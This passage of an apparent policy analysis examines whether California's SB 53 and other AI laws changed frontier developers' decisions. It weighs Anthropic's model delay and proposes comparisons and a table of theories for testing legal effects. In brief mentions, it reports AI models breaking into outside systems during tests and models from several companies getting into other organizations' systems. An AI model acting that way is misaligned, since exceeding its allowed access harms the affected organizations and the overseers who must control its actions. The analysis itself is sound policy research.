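Anthropic's own policy doesn't seem to have required the delay either. According to Constantin, the company had said weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Even past that threshold, both of the policy's promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. Amodei cited neither promise, and he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model even though it had kept the right not to. This weakens the case that written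 commitments are what hold developers back, though a company that delays voluntarily may choose not to next time.

The other explanations are harder to rule out:

- **Incidents.** Amodei denied that a specific incident caused the delay, but Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests, and the summer's events had changed the whole industry's view of the danger.
- **Staff pressure.** Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the letter on slowing down, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei also argues that responsible practices help the company recruit.
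- **Competition.** In September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race. A leader benefits from a rule that slows everyone, but loses ground by delaying only its own model. Commercial interest therefore explains Amodei's request for a federal law better than it explains the delay.
- **Planned legislation.** Twelve days before the announcement, California published recommendations for binding safety standards, independent testing during training, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that improves itself (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as a first move toward the rules he wanted from Congress.

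Planned legislation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a company that expects a strict rule next year may start adjusting now, partly to influence what the rule will contain. The law would then affect a development decision before it existed. California's existing audit laws put less pressure on developers. Moses notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that the state recently created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and a registry for people who audit AI, but that neither requires a developer to have an audit.

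Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic was ready to start the model in November, because it had not published a schedule. A delay caused by late computer chips or unfinished training data would look the same to them, although there is no sign that either was the problem. The decisions to halt releases and reassign staff are more convincing, because customers and employees will notice if the company reverses them.

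Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price isn't enough to tell what investors thought of the delay itself. Investors in Westphal and Zajac's study rewarded pay plans that companies never used, so a rising share price also doesn't prove that a company will do what it announced.

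### Has any company named the law?

No frontier developer is known to have cited SB 53 as its reason for delaying, changing or canceling a training run or release. The closest example under any AI law is the retirement of two old Stable Diffusion models, partly because of the EU AI Act.

Europe is the most promising place to look for others. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that frontier AI companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. A company might do this because of the AI Act, but also because of privacy law, competition law or a shortage of computing capacity. A delay also doesn't necessarily mean that the company made the model safer in the meantime.

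The lack of a named case is limited evidence against SB 53, because a law that works through routine rarely leaves a public trace. The public record can, however, rule out a large and visible effect, such as several developers holding back models and explaining that their frameworks left them no lawful choice.

### Comparisons that could settle the question

A few comparisons could separate the effect of the laws from everything else that happened in 2026.

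The simplest comparison follows the same developer before and after the law. Someone could score the developers' current frameworks the way Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 versions. But the break-ins and the arrival of much more capable models also happened in SB 53's first year, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. One way around this is to look at risks that SB 53 covers but that had nothing to do with the summer's incidents, such as nuclear and radiological weapons. If developers improved their tests for those too, the law would be a plausible cause. If they improved only containment and cybersecurity, the incidents would be a better explanation. Almost all the changes OpenAI described in August concerned containment and cybersecurity.

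Researchers could also compare developers that the law covers with those it does not. If Brookings is right that the law covers at most eight companies, then at least four of the 12 whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored are probably not covered. But such small groups can't support firm conclusions, and uncovered companies may copy the covered ones. Comparing models within one company would avoid some of these problems. A large developer might train one model above the 10²⁶ threshold and another below it, with the same staff and lawyers. If its reports were prompt for the first model and late for the second, that would suggest the law mattered, although companies may also take more care with their largest models for other reasons.

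The third comparison uses start dates. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later. Developers usually make one decision for the whole country, so Texas can't serve as a control group for New York. But researchers can compare the same developer just before and just after each date. If frameworks become more detailed in the weeks around January 1, when New York starts to require detail, the law is the obvious explanation. The EU's enforcement date is much less useful because it fell during the response to the Hugging Face intrusion.

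The theories predict different results:

| Theory | Same developer, before and after | Covered and uncovered developers | Around each start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic legislation | Little change in documents, none in decisions | No difference in decisions | No change in decisions |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Better documents, but staff skip as many tests | Covered developers only write better documents | Practice improves when audits begin, not when publication does |
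| Managerialization and legal endogeneity | More records, and vaguer promises that resemble each other | Covered frameworks converge, and others copy them | Auditors and officials accept the standard form |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff run more tests, but safeguards are as easy to defeat | Covered developers test more, but their models are no safer | Audits find good compliance without lower risk |
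| The laws work as intended | Bad results delay more launches, and safeguards get stronger | Covered developers improve more | Decisions change at or shortly before the date |

Published documents are not enough to fill in most of the table. For the second row, an investigator would have to know which tests staff skipped. California could find out some of this later, because a developer that redacts its published documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. For the fourth row, outsiders would have to try repeatedly to defeat each model's safeguards using the same methods.

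The most valuable evidence would be a list of bad test results and how each company responded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc slowdowns. Such a list would help with that and show whether a developer delays a model only soon after an embarrassing incident makes the news.

### What the first state reports can show

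The Office of Emergency Services' yearly incident summaries start in January 2027. The attorney general must publish a similar anonymized summary of reports from protected employees.

If the first incident summary contains no cases, that will be very weak evidence of safety. The office has taken the view that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, so it could truthfully report zero incidents for a year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into other organizations' systems. Even one reported incident would be more informative, since it would show that a developer or member of the public thought the definition could apply. But because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out most of the details to keep the company anonymous.

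The whistleblower summary could be more useful. A report that staff had skipped a promised test would be direct evidence of policy–practice decoupling, and public documents almost never contain such evidence. But a low number of reports could mean that companies behave well, or that employees are afraid to report or have never heard of the law. The total will be easier to interpret after a few years, especially if it changes when Illinois's audits begin.

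Neither summary has to cover the internal-use reports, so Bauer-Kahan could face the same uncertainty next year. The Office of Emergency Services could remove much of it by publishing how many developers have sent summaries, how many of those arrived on time, and how many described a risk that led the company to change its plans.
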